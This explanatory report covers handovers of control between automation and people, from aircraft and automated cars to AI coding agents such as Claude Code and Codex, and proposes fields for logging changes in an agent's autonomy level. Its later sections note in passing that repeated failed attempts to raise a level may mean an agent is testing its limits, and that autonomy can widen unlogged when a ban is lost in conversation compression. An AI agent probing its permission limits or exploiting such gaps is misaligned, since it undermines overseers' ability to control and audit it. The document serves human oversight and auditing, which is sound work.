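Operators' skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over after something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual.

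They also need to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how it was running. Someone who has to take over without warning must act on much less information. The programmer who returns from lunch to an agent in auto mode similarly has half an hour of edits to understand before deciding what to do next.

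Operators told to watch an automated system continuously may still miss a fault. Bainbridge cites 1950 research on vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so the readings look normal until the fault is too large to correct and control is lost. Bainbridge therefore recommends that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

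Operators can keep their skills by running the process by hand for part of each shift, or by practising on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job. Bainbridge's paper relies on other people's studies and does not measure how quickly skills fade or how much practice is enough.

The danger also depends on whether the work can stop. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. A programmer can often halt a coding agent and spend an hour reading its changes, but pilots in flight have to keep the aircraft under control while they work out what has happened.

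### How quickly drivers respond

A driver taking over from automation on a motorway also has little time to think. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They define takeover time as the time from a takeover request or a critical event on the road until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h covers about 90 metres.

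Average takeover times for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors and adjust their seats before taking the wheel, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. Some of the fastest responses involved dangerously hard braking or steering.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which gives better evidence of cause and effect.

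| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Using a handheld device, compared with not using one | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else (five or fewer studies) | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| A request to take over, compared with no request | 0.58 seconds shorter |
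| A request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one alone (five or fewer studies) | 1.41 seconds shorter |

Drivers who had to notice the event themselves took about half a second longer than those who received a request. Across all studies, however, the raw average was shorter without a request (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds). This is probably because the experiments without requests more often used Level 2 automation, where drivers were already supposed to be watching the road.

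Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. The averages also left out drivers who did not respond at all, although they are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that their results cannot show how much time is safe.

A newer review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, treats takeover time as the minimum drivers must be given, since with less they may be unable to take over safely and comfortably. Drivers also need time after they first move the wheel or pedals. In simulator experiments, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that speed and steering took eight to ten seconds to settle, and that heart rate and skin conductance took longer. Adding those eight to ten seconds to the average takeover time gives 11 to 13 seconds, or roughly 400 metres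 at 120 km/h. The total is approximate because the figures come from different experiments.

### Asiana Flight 214

A person can also be in control of something without knowing it. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that the automation had stopped controlling the plane's speed and that none of the three pilots in the cockpit had noticed. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* gives this sequence:

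1. The plane was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change. The autopilot began to climb instead, because the plane was below the altitude that the pilot had selected earlier.
2. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, then switched to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.
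3. At 500 feet, the speed was correct at 137 knots, but it was falling rapidly. The engines were still at idle and the plane was descending much too fast.
4. At about 200 feet, the crew realised that the plane was too low and too slow. They tried to abandon the landing only below 100 feet, when the plane could no longer climb away.

The pilot flying had started this transition, but only meant to stop the climb. In ISO/IEC's terms, the autothrottle released a control point and no controller took it over, so nobody was controlling the speed until the last seconds.

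Such an error is called mode confusion, which occurs when people are mistaken about which mode the automation is in or what that mode does. All three pilots on Flight 214 missed the switch to HOLD. The pilot flying also believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling the speed by itself and would always maintain a safe minimum. The autothrottle had a feature for this, but the feature did not work in HOLD. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) attributes the loss of automatic speed control to this pilot's "faulty mental model" of the automation.

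The cockpit display signaled the new mode for ten seconds, but nobody saw it. AeroSafety World reports NTSB investigator William Bramble's explanation. The pilot flying was a captain in training, and his instructor, also a captain, was busy moving the flaps. The trainee had not called out that he had selected flight level change, although the airline's procedures required it. The crew also checked the speed less because they believed it was under automatic control. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice that it was too low, and the trainee took at least 24. Each then thought the other was responsible for abandoning the landing.

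According to FlightGlobal, a test pilot for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, told investigators that he did not understand the same autothrottle feature on a similar aircraft. The mistake happened even though an Asiana ground instructor had warned a class that included the trainee about this exception.

Besides mode confusion, the NTSB blamed the crash on the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of the speed and their delay in abandoning the landing. It listed fatigue and the complexity of the automation as contributing factors. Lack of practice also played a part, much as Bainbridge had warned. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* presentation notes that Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible and that its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. In the NTSB's view, with more manual flying in training, the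 trainee would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power.

The plane had a low-speed alert, but its designers had intended it for cruising, when the crew has more height and time to recover. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA to have experts develop requirements for alerts that suit the phase of flight. It also asked for a review of how the 777 controls speed, to help manufacturers make such systems more intuitive.

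### What the person taking over needs to know

Control can pass to someone who has not noticed the change, does not know what it involves, or does not have time to respond. The table lists what that person needs to know, with examples from Flight 214 and a coding session.

| What the person needs to know | On Flight 214 | In a coding session |
|---|---|---|
| That the level has changed | The display announced HOLD for ten seconds | Prompts return after repeated blocks |
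| Which tasks are now theirs | Controlling the speed | Deciding on each action that needs approval |
| Which protections no longer apply | The automatic minimum speed | The classifier's review of shell commands |
| The current state and where it is heading | Engines at idle, speed falling | Unread edits, failing tests, commands still running |
| How much time they have | Seconds | Often as long as they like, once the agent stops |

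The evidence is better on how to attract attention than on what to tell people afterwards. Drivers, at least, respond faster to sound and vibration than to a visual signal alone. Zhang and colleagues did not find that responses were faster still when signals also indicated where the hazard was, although such signals might still help drivers respond well. Bainbridge warns that too many flashing red lights confuse operators.

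An override needs as clear a signal as a request does, because people can start a transition without realizing what it changes. The trainee on Flight 214 moved the thrust levers himself and did not know that he had turned off automatic speed control. A programmer who switches from auto mode to Manual can make a similar mistake by forgetting that the switch restores an old rule allowing every shell command.

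The system also needs some sign that the person has understood. A click on "OK" is a poor sign, because people can click through a notice as easily as through an approval prompt. Pilots' callouts require a little more, because a pilot has to know what the new mode is to name it aloud, and the other pilot can object.

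## Records of control changes in automated vehicles

Some automated cars must carry a recorder that logs each change of control, because a driver can be mistaken about what the car was doing before a crash. Similarly, the pilots of Flight 214 did not know that automatic speed control had stopped, so they could not have said afterwards when it did.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies what such a recorder must store. It applies to automated lane keeping systems, which do all the driving on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver can look away but must be ready to take over, as with a Level 3 system on SAE International's scale. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only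 if it can change lanes by itself while coming to a safe stop.

The recorder is a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It is separate from the event data recorder that many cars already have, which stores measurements such as speed and braking around the time of a crash.

### From activation to a safe stop

The lane keeping system is off whenever the driver starts the engine, and only a deliberate action by the driver can turn it on. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over. The recorder must be working, and the car must detect no fault in itself and no problem with the road or the weather. If any of these conditions lapses during the drive, for example because the recorder fails or the driver unfastens the seat belt, the car must normally prompt the driver to take over at once.

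Turning the system on is a widening, and the recorder stores an entry for it.

While the system drives, the car monitors signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If fewer than two of these signs have confirmed the driver's availability within the last 30 seconds, the car gives a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand, the regulation's term for a request that the driver take over.

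Events on the road can also lead to a transition demand. Planned events are known in advance, such as the exit from the motorway. The car must issue the demand early enough that it can stop before the event if the driver never responds. When the car detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load that has fallen from a truck, it must issue the demand immediately.

At 130 km/h, the demand must come at least 520 metres before the exit, unless the car slows down in the meantime. The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond, during which the car covers about 360 metres. Braking at 4 m/s², the most that the regulation normally intends for such a stop, takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

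The recorder stores each transition demand with one of eight reasons:

- a planned event
- an unplanned event
- an unavailable driver
- a driver who has left the seat or unfastened the belt
- a system failure
- braking by the driver
- acceleration by the driver
- use of the indicator by the driver

With the last three, the car makes the request, but the driver has started the change. When a driver brakes without holding the wheel, turning the system off would leave nobody steering, so the system keeps driving and demands a full takeover. If the driver brakes while holding the wheel, the system turns off and the recorder stores a deactivation by braking.

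The car keeps driving during the demand. It may slow down but should not stop unless the traffic requires it. It must switch off any films or other entertainment on its own screens. Within four seconds, it must strengthen the warning and add one the driver can feel, such as a vibration. The regulation does not require an entry for this escalation.

The driver can take over by using the off control, by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. The recorder can log each of these four actions as the reason the system turned off. During a transition demand, the system also turns off if the driver takes hold of the wheel and the car confirms that the driver is paying attention. None of the four reasons covers this case, although taking hold of the wheel may be the most natural response to the demand. The four reasons are a minimum, so a manufacturer can add another.

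Sometimes a driver tries to take over and fails. If the car detects that the driver's steering or braking is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or ignore the input. The recorder must store this as a separate entry, because otherwise someone reading the log could think the driver had done nothing.

If nobody responds to the demand, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting, well above the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found. After a severe failure, it may start immediately. The car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, the system turns off and stays unavailable until someone restarts the engine. The recorder stores the start of the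 manoeuvre and records any severe failure as a separate entry.

### What a drive looks like in the log

The table shows what the recorder might store for an invented drive. The last column is for the reader and would not be in the log.

| Time | Entry | Reason | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:42:10 | Activation | | The driver turned the system on after joining the motorway |
| 17:58:31 | Transition demand | Unplanned event | The lane markings disappeared at roadworks |
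| 17:58:35 | Deactivation | Override on steering control | The driver steered around the first cones |
| 18:06:02 | Activation | | The driver turned the system on again |
| 18:21:40 | Transition demand | Driver unavailable | The driver had fallen asleep and missed the warning |
| 18:21:50 | Minimum risk manoeuvre | | The car began to stop |

The log shows the direction of each change and a broad cause, but not which unplanned event occurred, so roadworks and fog look the same. A deactivation by steering also looks the same whether the driver was avoiding a hazard or just wanted to drive. The demand four seconds earlier explains the deactivation at 17:58. Without that demand, the log could not show whether the takeover was optional or mandatory, a distinction Lu and colleagues make.

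A reader can work out the level before and after each change, although the entries do not state it. When the lane keeping system turns off, the car must not switch automatically to a lesser aid that continues to steer or control the speed. Every deactivation therefore returns all of the driving to the driver, apart from brief steering support and safety systems such as emergency braking. If the system could hand over to several different levels, a reader could no longer work out the level this way.

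Some other entries record events in which control does not change. For example, the recorder logs the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, after which the system continues to drive. Any braking by the system harder than 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre. The recorder has to keep a permanent entry for a routine lane change only if it happened shortly before certain other events, such as a collision or an override.

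Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, accurate to within one second either way. If several events share a timestamp, the log must still show their order. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running. These requirements are good enough for establishing who had control, but less good for measuring reaction times. Because each timestamp can be off by a second, the four seconds recorded between the demand and the takeover at 17:58 could have been anywhere from two to six.

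The regulation does not set a minimum storage capacity, but the manufacturer must document the capacity. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. According to a note in the 2023 text, the responsible working party was considering 2,500 timestamps, to cover about six months of use, or about 14 a day. A driver who used the system four times a day and received one demand each time would produce 12 timestamps.

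The data must survive an impact as severe as those in the UN's crash tests for cars, and remain readable through the car's standard diagnostic port even if the main power supply has failed. The recorder also needs protection against tampering, including deletion. National law determines who may read the data.

### What the recorder is for

The recorder's stated purpose has changed. Doherty (2021), in *Regulatory advances in highly automated driving*, quotes the UN's original framework, which called for data that could establish the cause of any crash and identify the status of the system and the driver. A year later, the group developing the requirements described the primary aim as monitoring overall safety and identifying when the automated system was in control. According to the session report in *UN R157* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2022), the responsible working party agreed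 that people could also use the data to settle liability, but that this was not the main goal.

An investigator explaining a single crash needs detailed data from the minute or so before it. A regulator monitoring safety also needs records of successful takeovers, to work out what share of takeover requests goes unanswered. Regulation 157's log has entries for both purposes, but a manufacturer that recorded control changes only around crashes would miss most of the evidence needed to monitor safety.

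The entries alone do not fully meet either purpose. For instance, the recorder logs that the car classified the driver as unavailable, but it does not have to store the signs the car used to do so. An investigator who suspects that the monitoring was wrong would need other data.

### Why the state at impact is not enough

Suppose three cars crash while their automated systems are off. The first driver had taken control twenty minutes earlier. The second was asked to take control, did nothing for nine seconds, and grabbed the wheel just before the impact. The third was asked only two seconds before the impact, because the system had failed. A record of whether the system was on at impact would be identical for all three, although the first crash happened in ordinary manual driving and the third may have been due to a defect.

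Regulation 157 links the recorder of control changes to the event data recorder, which stores crash data. Anyone who retrieves the crash data must also be able to retrieve the control entries from at least the last 30 seconds before the event data recorder was triggered. If there are no entries from that period, the last activation or deactivation since the driver switched on the car must be available instead. Where privacy law requires it, the retrieved data give the time between each entry and the trigger instead of the date and time.

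Thirty seconds is long enough for the shortest complete sequence at top speed, which takes 19 seconds (ten of unanswered demand and nine of braking). It may be too short if the manufacturer gives the driver more time to respond or the car has to change lanes before it stops.

The US road safety agency NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 driver assistance system, had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. In its June 2022 summary, the agency reported that Autopilot had stopped controlling the vehicle, on average, less than one second before the first impact.

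A count limited to crashes with the system engaged at impact would have left out crashes like these. Few drivers could have done much in the time that remained. However, the average does not show why Autopilot disengaged in each case or whether the driver had already reacted, so it is weak evidence for the suspicion that the system switches itself off to avoid blame. An investigator would need the reason for each disengagement to test that suspicion.

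NHTSA's 2021 standing order on crash reports uses a wider window. It can cover a crash if the automated or Level 2 system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The June 2025 version kept this rule. In 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve collecting these reports for another three years, with changes meant to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information.

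At 120 km/h, a car covers a kilometre in 30 seconds, so the window will include some crashes in which the driver took over without difficulty and then made an unrelated mistake. The window is acceptable for deciding which crashes to report, because investigators can set the irrelevant ones aside later, but it would be a poor rule for deciding who was at fault.

### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road, but on 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems in general. The rules cover systems that need no person ready to take over, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that every vehicle under the new rules must have a data storage system that records safety-relevant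 information and makes it available for oversight.

The two sets have much the same technical content but different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 lets countries recognise each other's approvals of a vehicle, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 leaves each country to put the requirements into its own law. A country that finds it cannot do so must give the forum its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

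Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News expected it to take effect sooner, about a month after the vote.

The recorder requirements began as voluntary guidance. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* recommends time-stamped entries when a feature turns on or off, when the car leaves the conditions the system was designed for, and when it carries out a fallback. It also recommends continuous data on the car's movement and sensors around events such as collisions. UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025) records that the forum endorsed guidance on these recorders in June 2025. By January 2026, the drafters had moved the guidance into annexes of the two sets of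 rules, according to UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* (2026).

The table compares the new approach with Regulation 157.

| | Regulation 157 | The 2026 rules and their guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Lane keeping on motorway-like roads, with a driver on call | Automated driving systems in general, with or without a person on call |
| Control changes | Activations, deactivations and transition demands, with listed reasons | Activations, deactivations, departures from the design conditions and fallbacks |
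| Data around a crash | Control entries from the last 30 seconds, alongside the separate crash recorder's data | Continuous data on movement and sensors, including images |
| Storage | A recorder fitted to the vehicle | On or off the vehicle |
| Access | Standard diagnostic port | An interface that follows a public standard, with activations and deactivations also on the car's display |

The last two rows draw on UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Data protection rules can limit who sees the timestamps on the display, but an owner could still find out whether the system was on without hiring a specialist to read the recorder.

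Images may be the most useful addition, because they could show which unplanned event a car encountered. In April 2026, the group responsible for the recorder requirements agreed to make images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event until seven seconds after it, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). Under Regulation 157, a driver normally has ten seconds to answer a transition demand. If a driver ignored a demand for nine seconds before a collision, the images would begin two seconds after the demand, and investigators would still need the control entries to find out when it was issued.

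The new rules also make monitoring after approval more important. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and its reports from vehicles in use than on tests with a fixed pass mark. A regulator who approves a car partly on the promise of such reports needs records from ordinary driving as well as crashes.

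### When a change of control begins and ends

The countries that wrote the new rules are still discussing exactly what a recorder should log, partly because a change of control can take time. A car might alert its driver that the exit is two minutes away, later issue a takeover request, and then gradually reduce its steering as the driver takes the wheel. Any of these moments could count as the start of the transition.

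GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises several proposals from September and October 2026 on handing control back to the driver. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council point out that the rules do not clearly define when a deactivation started by the system begins. They propose that an early notice to prepare should not count as the start. They also want the system to reduce its control gradually and to increase it again if the car starts to respond unsafely. If the driver has asked to take over but is not suitably engaged when the time runs out, the system could cancel the procedure and continue driving, but it would have to tell the driver promptly that it had cancelled and why.

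If the forum accepts these changes, one timestamp per takeover will no longer be enough. Suppose a driver asks to take over and the car begins to release the steering, but then takes full control back because the driver is looking at a phone. A log of only completed deactivations would miss this, and recording only the start would make it look as if the driver was in control. The recorder would need separate entries for the start, the end and any cancellation, with a reason for the cancellation.

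A British paper from September, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, raises a similar question about when a feature should count as deactivated after a fallback has brought the car to a safe stop, and about what the recorder should store from then on. The car may have stopped because of a collision, a fault, an unresponsive driver, conditions it was not designed for or an external command that disabled the system. Someone may then have to move the car, and a record that ends when it stops will not show who moved it.

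That person may not be in the car. Another British paper distinguishes remote assistance, where someone supplies information while the system keeps driving, from remote driving, where someone elsewhere drives. Only remote driving transfers control, but remote assistance could still explain why the car made a particular decision. A recorder designed for a driver and one system would have to allow for at least one more possible controller.

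A useful log must sometimes include transitions that did not happen, such as takeovers that the car prevented. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, describes recorder entries that show whether the system requested a takeover and what it did to stop one that it assessed as unsafe. The entry for prevented takeovers is broader than Regulation 157's entry for suppressed driver input, which concerns an imminent collision.

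### California's disengagement reports

Crashes are rare, so regulators have also tried to learn from takeovers that ended safely. For years, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing automated cars on public roads to report disengagements annually. A disengagement meant the automated mode had turned off because the technology failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately.

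For each disengagement, the company had to state who or what initiated it: the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger. It also had to give the type of road and describe the cause in plain language, which allowed more detail than a fixed list of reasons. Companies also reported how many miles their cars had driven in automated mode, which made it easy to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

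Such rankings were unreliable, largely because each company had to judge which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Suppose two companies have identical cars, and each company's test drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles. The first company reports every takeover. The second replays each one in a simulator and reports only the ten in which the car would otherwise have hit something. The first company then reports one disengagement per 1,000 miles and the second reports one per 10,000, although their cars are equally safe.

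Companies also tested on different roads. A company that tested on quiet suburban streets could expect fewer disengagements than one in the centre of San Francisco, and a company could lower its rate by moving its tests to easier roads. Measuring disengagements per mile could also discourage caution, since a test driver who took over early whenever in doubt would make the company look worse. The rates were more useful for tracking one company over time, provided it kept the same routes and reporting rule.

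In April 2025, the department proposed replacing the disengagement reports with reports on other events, including hard braking, vehicles immobilised on the road and system failures that affect the driving task. A car's sensors can measure hard braking without anyone judging whether a takeover was necessary, so companies' counts should be easier to compare, at least on similar roads. But a count of hard braking would miss cases where a test driver saw the danger early and steered calmly around it.

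## Records of level changes in AI agents

A car's lane keeping system is either on or off, so a reader can tell who was driving from a log entry as short as "activation". An AI agent may work at any of several levels, with exceptions for particular commands, and it may start subagents that work at other levels. A reader can infer less from such a short entry about an agent, so the agent's log needs more detail.

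### What a record should contain

| Field | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time | Which actions came before the change and which came after |
| Session and agent | Whose level changed, if several agents were working |
| Earlier and new level | What the agent could do before and after |
| Initiator | Who or what started the change |
| Trigger | The act or condition that set it off |
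| Rule and model version | Which rules and software were in force |
| Scope | Which part of the work the new level covers |
| Expiry | When the new level ends, or what ends it |
| Pending action | What the agent was waiting to do at the time |
| Outcome | Whether the change took effect |

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It defines each level by the tools the agent may use to read information, the tools it may use to change things, and the checks it cannot bypass. Two sessions in the same mode can differ in all three, so the name of a mode does not fully describe a level.

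A mode's rules can also change between software versions. For example, according to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode has by default blocked requests for credentials from a cloud machine's internal metadata service since version 2.1.257. If an agent made such a request in auto mode, an investigator needs the version number to tell whether the agent got past the rule or the rule did not exist yet. Each log entry can hold a short identifier for the rules in force, which keeps the log far smaller than copying in every rule, provided that the organisation keeps the rules themselves.

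The pending action matters because a level can change while the agent is waiting for a decision. For example, the programmer might press Shift+Tab while auto mode's classifier is still checking a command. If the new mode would not have sent the command to the classifier, Claude Code discards the classifier's result and normally prompts the programmer instead. The check then starts at one level and finishes at another. If the record omits the pending action, a reader could easily attribute the programmer's decision to the classifier.

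Failed attempts to change level belong in the log, with an outcome that marks them as failed so that no one counts them as transitions. Several failed attempts to raise a level may indicate a faulty configuration or an agent that is testing its limits.

An agent's records also need more precise times than a car's. The UN lets recorders for lane keeping systems round times to the nearest second, but an agent may start several actions within a second.

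### A sample log

The table shows three entries from an invented version of the session with the failing tests. Here the programmer starts with an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, and switches to Opus 5.5 after the first entry.

| Field | Failed attempt | Widening | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:01:52.305 | 14:06:30.412 | 14:24:09.118 |
| Session and agent | Session 81, main agent | Session 81, main agent | Session 81, main agent |
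| Earlier level | Manual | Manual | Auto |
| New level | Manual (auto requested) | Auto | Approval prompts, auto paused |
| Initiator | User | User | System |
| Trigger | Request for auto mode | User chose "Yes, and switch to auto mode" | Three refusals in a row |
| Rule and model version | Rules 12, Opus 4.5 | Rules 12, Opus 5.5 | Rules 12, Opus 5.5 |
| Scope | Whole session | Whole session | Whole session |
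| Expiry | Not applicable | Next switch or pause | User approves the pending action |
| Pending action | None | `npm test` | `git reset --hard` |
| Outcome | Failed: model does not support auto mode | Completed | Completed |

The failed attempt follows the behaviour of the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building programs on Claude Code. According to Anthropic, a program's request for auto mode returns an error while an unsupported model is active. If the program switches to an unsupported model during auto mode, the session drops to Manual and stays there, even after the program switches back, until something requests auto mode again. Without the model version in the log, it would be hard to tell why the same request failed at one moment and succeeded a few minutes later.

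The command pending in the last entry would discard all changes to tracked files that the programmer had not yet committed to version control. A reader of the log can see that the agent had worked under the classifier's review for almost 18 minutes before the prompts came back, and what the programmer had to decide when they did.

### What Claude Code and Codex log

Claude Code can export its events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs and measurements from software. One of these events, `permission_mode_changed`, is close to a transition record. According to Anthropic, it contains a timestamp, the earlier mode, the new mode and what triggered the change, such as pressing Shift+Tab, the end of plan mode or a failed check on whether auto mode may run. It also identifies the session and, as far as possible, the user.

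The event has no field for who or what initiated the change, so a reader has to infer this from the trigger. A keypress suggests a person at the keyboard, but some events have no trigger, including those in which a program changes the mode through the Agent SDK. A reader would most need an explanation for these changes, because there may have been no person present to ask. The event also has no fields for scope, expiry or the pending action.

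A separate event, `tool_decision`, records how each action was allowed or refused. Its source field has separate values for a user's temporary approval, permanent approval, refusal and dismissal of the prompt, and another for decisions by hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points. Almost all other decisions have the source `config`, whether they came from a project setting, an organisation's policy, the permission mode, a saved rule or the classifier. The classifier's verdict has its own field, and an optional field can identify the built-in rule behind a block by the classifier. No field identifies the permission rule or setting that refused an action.

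Since version 2.1.301, `tool_decision` has also included the mode in force when each check began. If one action has the mode Manual and the next has auto, the level must have changed in between, even if the reason is missing.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* listed events that Codex logs. One marks the start of each conversation and includes the sandbox and approval policy. Another shows whether each action was approved and whether the decision came from the user or the configuration. Each event also includes the conversation's identifier and the model, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. The list had no event for a change of sandbox or approval policy during a session, although users can make such changes with a command. OpenAI called the listed events representative, so Codex may log others.

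Codex's logs record some approvals more precisely than Claude Code's. According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The second option gives the agent more autonomy. *OpenTelemetry events*, an early description of Codex's logs by the OpenAI developer vishnu-oai, lists a separate value for session-long approval. Claude Code records both one-time and session-long approvals of file edits as `user_temporary`, so a reader of the log cannot tell whether the programmer allowed one edit or all edits for the session.

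Codex's logs also distinguish human from automated approvals. A code change in March 2026 gave approvals by the reviewer agent their own source value (gabec-openai, 2026, *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly*). Without that value, a count of human approvals could include decisions made by the reviewer agent.

| Field | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Level at the start of a session | No entry, but the mode appears with the first decision on an action | Sandbox and approval policy |
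| Earlier and new level | Both | No change event listed |
| Initiator | Missing, though the trigger may suggest it | Missing for changes of setting |
| Trigger | Usually present | Missing for changes of setting |
| Rule version | Optional, and only for an organisation's managed settings | Not listed |
| Scope and expiry | Missing | Only the difference between one action and a whole session |
| Pending action | Missing, but a reader can look for it among nearby events | Missing for changes of setting |

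Claude Code briefly exported more detail. In versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311, an event about safety checks could include the reason for a decision, the settings file that contained the rule, and whether an approval applied once or for the session. Anthropic removed the event in version 2.1.312, and no setting restores it. The software can evidently produce several of the missing fields, so their absence is not due to a technical limit.

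OpenTelemetry also publishes naming conventions for generative AI, so that one program can analyze logs from different companies' agents. The 2025 versions had names for an agent, a conversation and a tool call, but none for a permission mode or a change of autonomy level. Companies don't always use the existing names. Claude Code, for example, uses its own names and counting method to report how much text a model has read, and Anthropic explains how to convert the figures.

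Neither tool sends these exports unless an organisation turns them on. Even then, Claude Code leaves out the text of commands unless the organisation asks for it, with good reason, because commands can contain passwords and customers' data. A reader who searches nearby events for the pending action in the sample log would find that it was a shell command, but not that the command was `git reset --hard`.

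### Transitions that leave no entry

A log of mode changes is empty for any session that stays in one mode from start to finish. A session run entirely in auto mode therefore produces the same log as one run entirely in Manual, although a human approved almost no actions in the first and most actions in the second. Such empty logs are now common, because auto mode is the built-in default for most interactive sessions.

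The remedy is an opening entry that records the level and its origin. In a terminal, Claude Code takes its starting mode from a command-line option if there is one, then from a settings file, and otherwise from the built-in default. Recording the origin would distinguish a programmer who chose auto mode from one who started in it unknowingly. A resumed session also needs a new opening entry, because its mode or the rules may have changed in the meantime.

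Standing rules cause a different gap. When the programmer clicks "don't ask again" for `npm test`, the mode remains Manual, so the log has no mode-change event, only a single decision with the source `user_permanent`. If the agent then runs the tests 200 more times in the terminal, those runs have the source `config`, with no reference to the click that allowed them. In a program built with the Agent SDK, all 200 would have the source `user_permanent`, so a count of permanent approvals would be 201 instead of one.

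A user can also write a rule directly into a personal settings file. Claude Code has an event for changes to organisation-managed settings, but none for changes to a user's own rules. When a new rule reduces the number of prompts, the log doesn't show why, and a reader might conclude that the agent had started doing safer work. A better log would record each new or deleted rule and include the rule's identifier in every automatic approval.

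The pause after repeated refusals may also be missing from the log. Anthropic's documentation does not specify whether it produces a mode-change event. If it doesn't, a reader can look for several classifier refusals followed by a user decision with no classifier verdict while the mode is still auto. This method is unreliable because a user can write a rule that makes auto mode ask about certain commands, and the answer to such a prompt may look the same in the log. Some refusals also don't count towards the limit that triggers the pause, so a reader's count may differ from Claude Code's.

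A widening of an agent's autonomy is even harder to find when it results from a lost instruction, such as a ban on pushing code that disappears when the harness compresses the conversation. Claude Code logs that the compression happened, how it started and how much it shortened the conversation, but not whether it removed a ban. To find out, an investigator would need the programmer's messages, which the export omits by default.

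### Subagents that inherit a level

One decision can change the level of several agents. If a programmer switches an agent to auto mode and it then starts five subagents, all six work in auto mode. Under Anthropic's rules, subagents inherit plan, accept-edits, auto and bypass modes from the main session.

Each subagent should have its own opening entry that lists its parent as the initiator and links to the entry from which it inherited its level. Listing the user as the initiator for all six agents would make one decision look like six, and a single entry for the main agent would hide the other five. If someone later finds that the original switch was a mistake, they can follow the links to all the work it affected.

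Claude Code records much of the information needed for such links. Since version 2.1.310, events from a subagent have included its own identifier and, if another subagent started or last resumed it, that subagent's identifier. Each recorded decision about a subagent's action includes the subagent's mode instead of the session's. Claude Code reports the origin of the subagent's definition file only in an event it sends when the subagent finishes and returns its result, so this information may never reach the log if the subagent crashes first.

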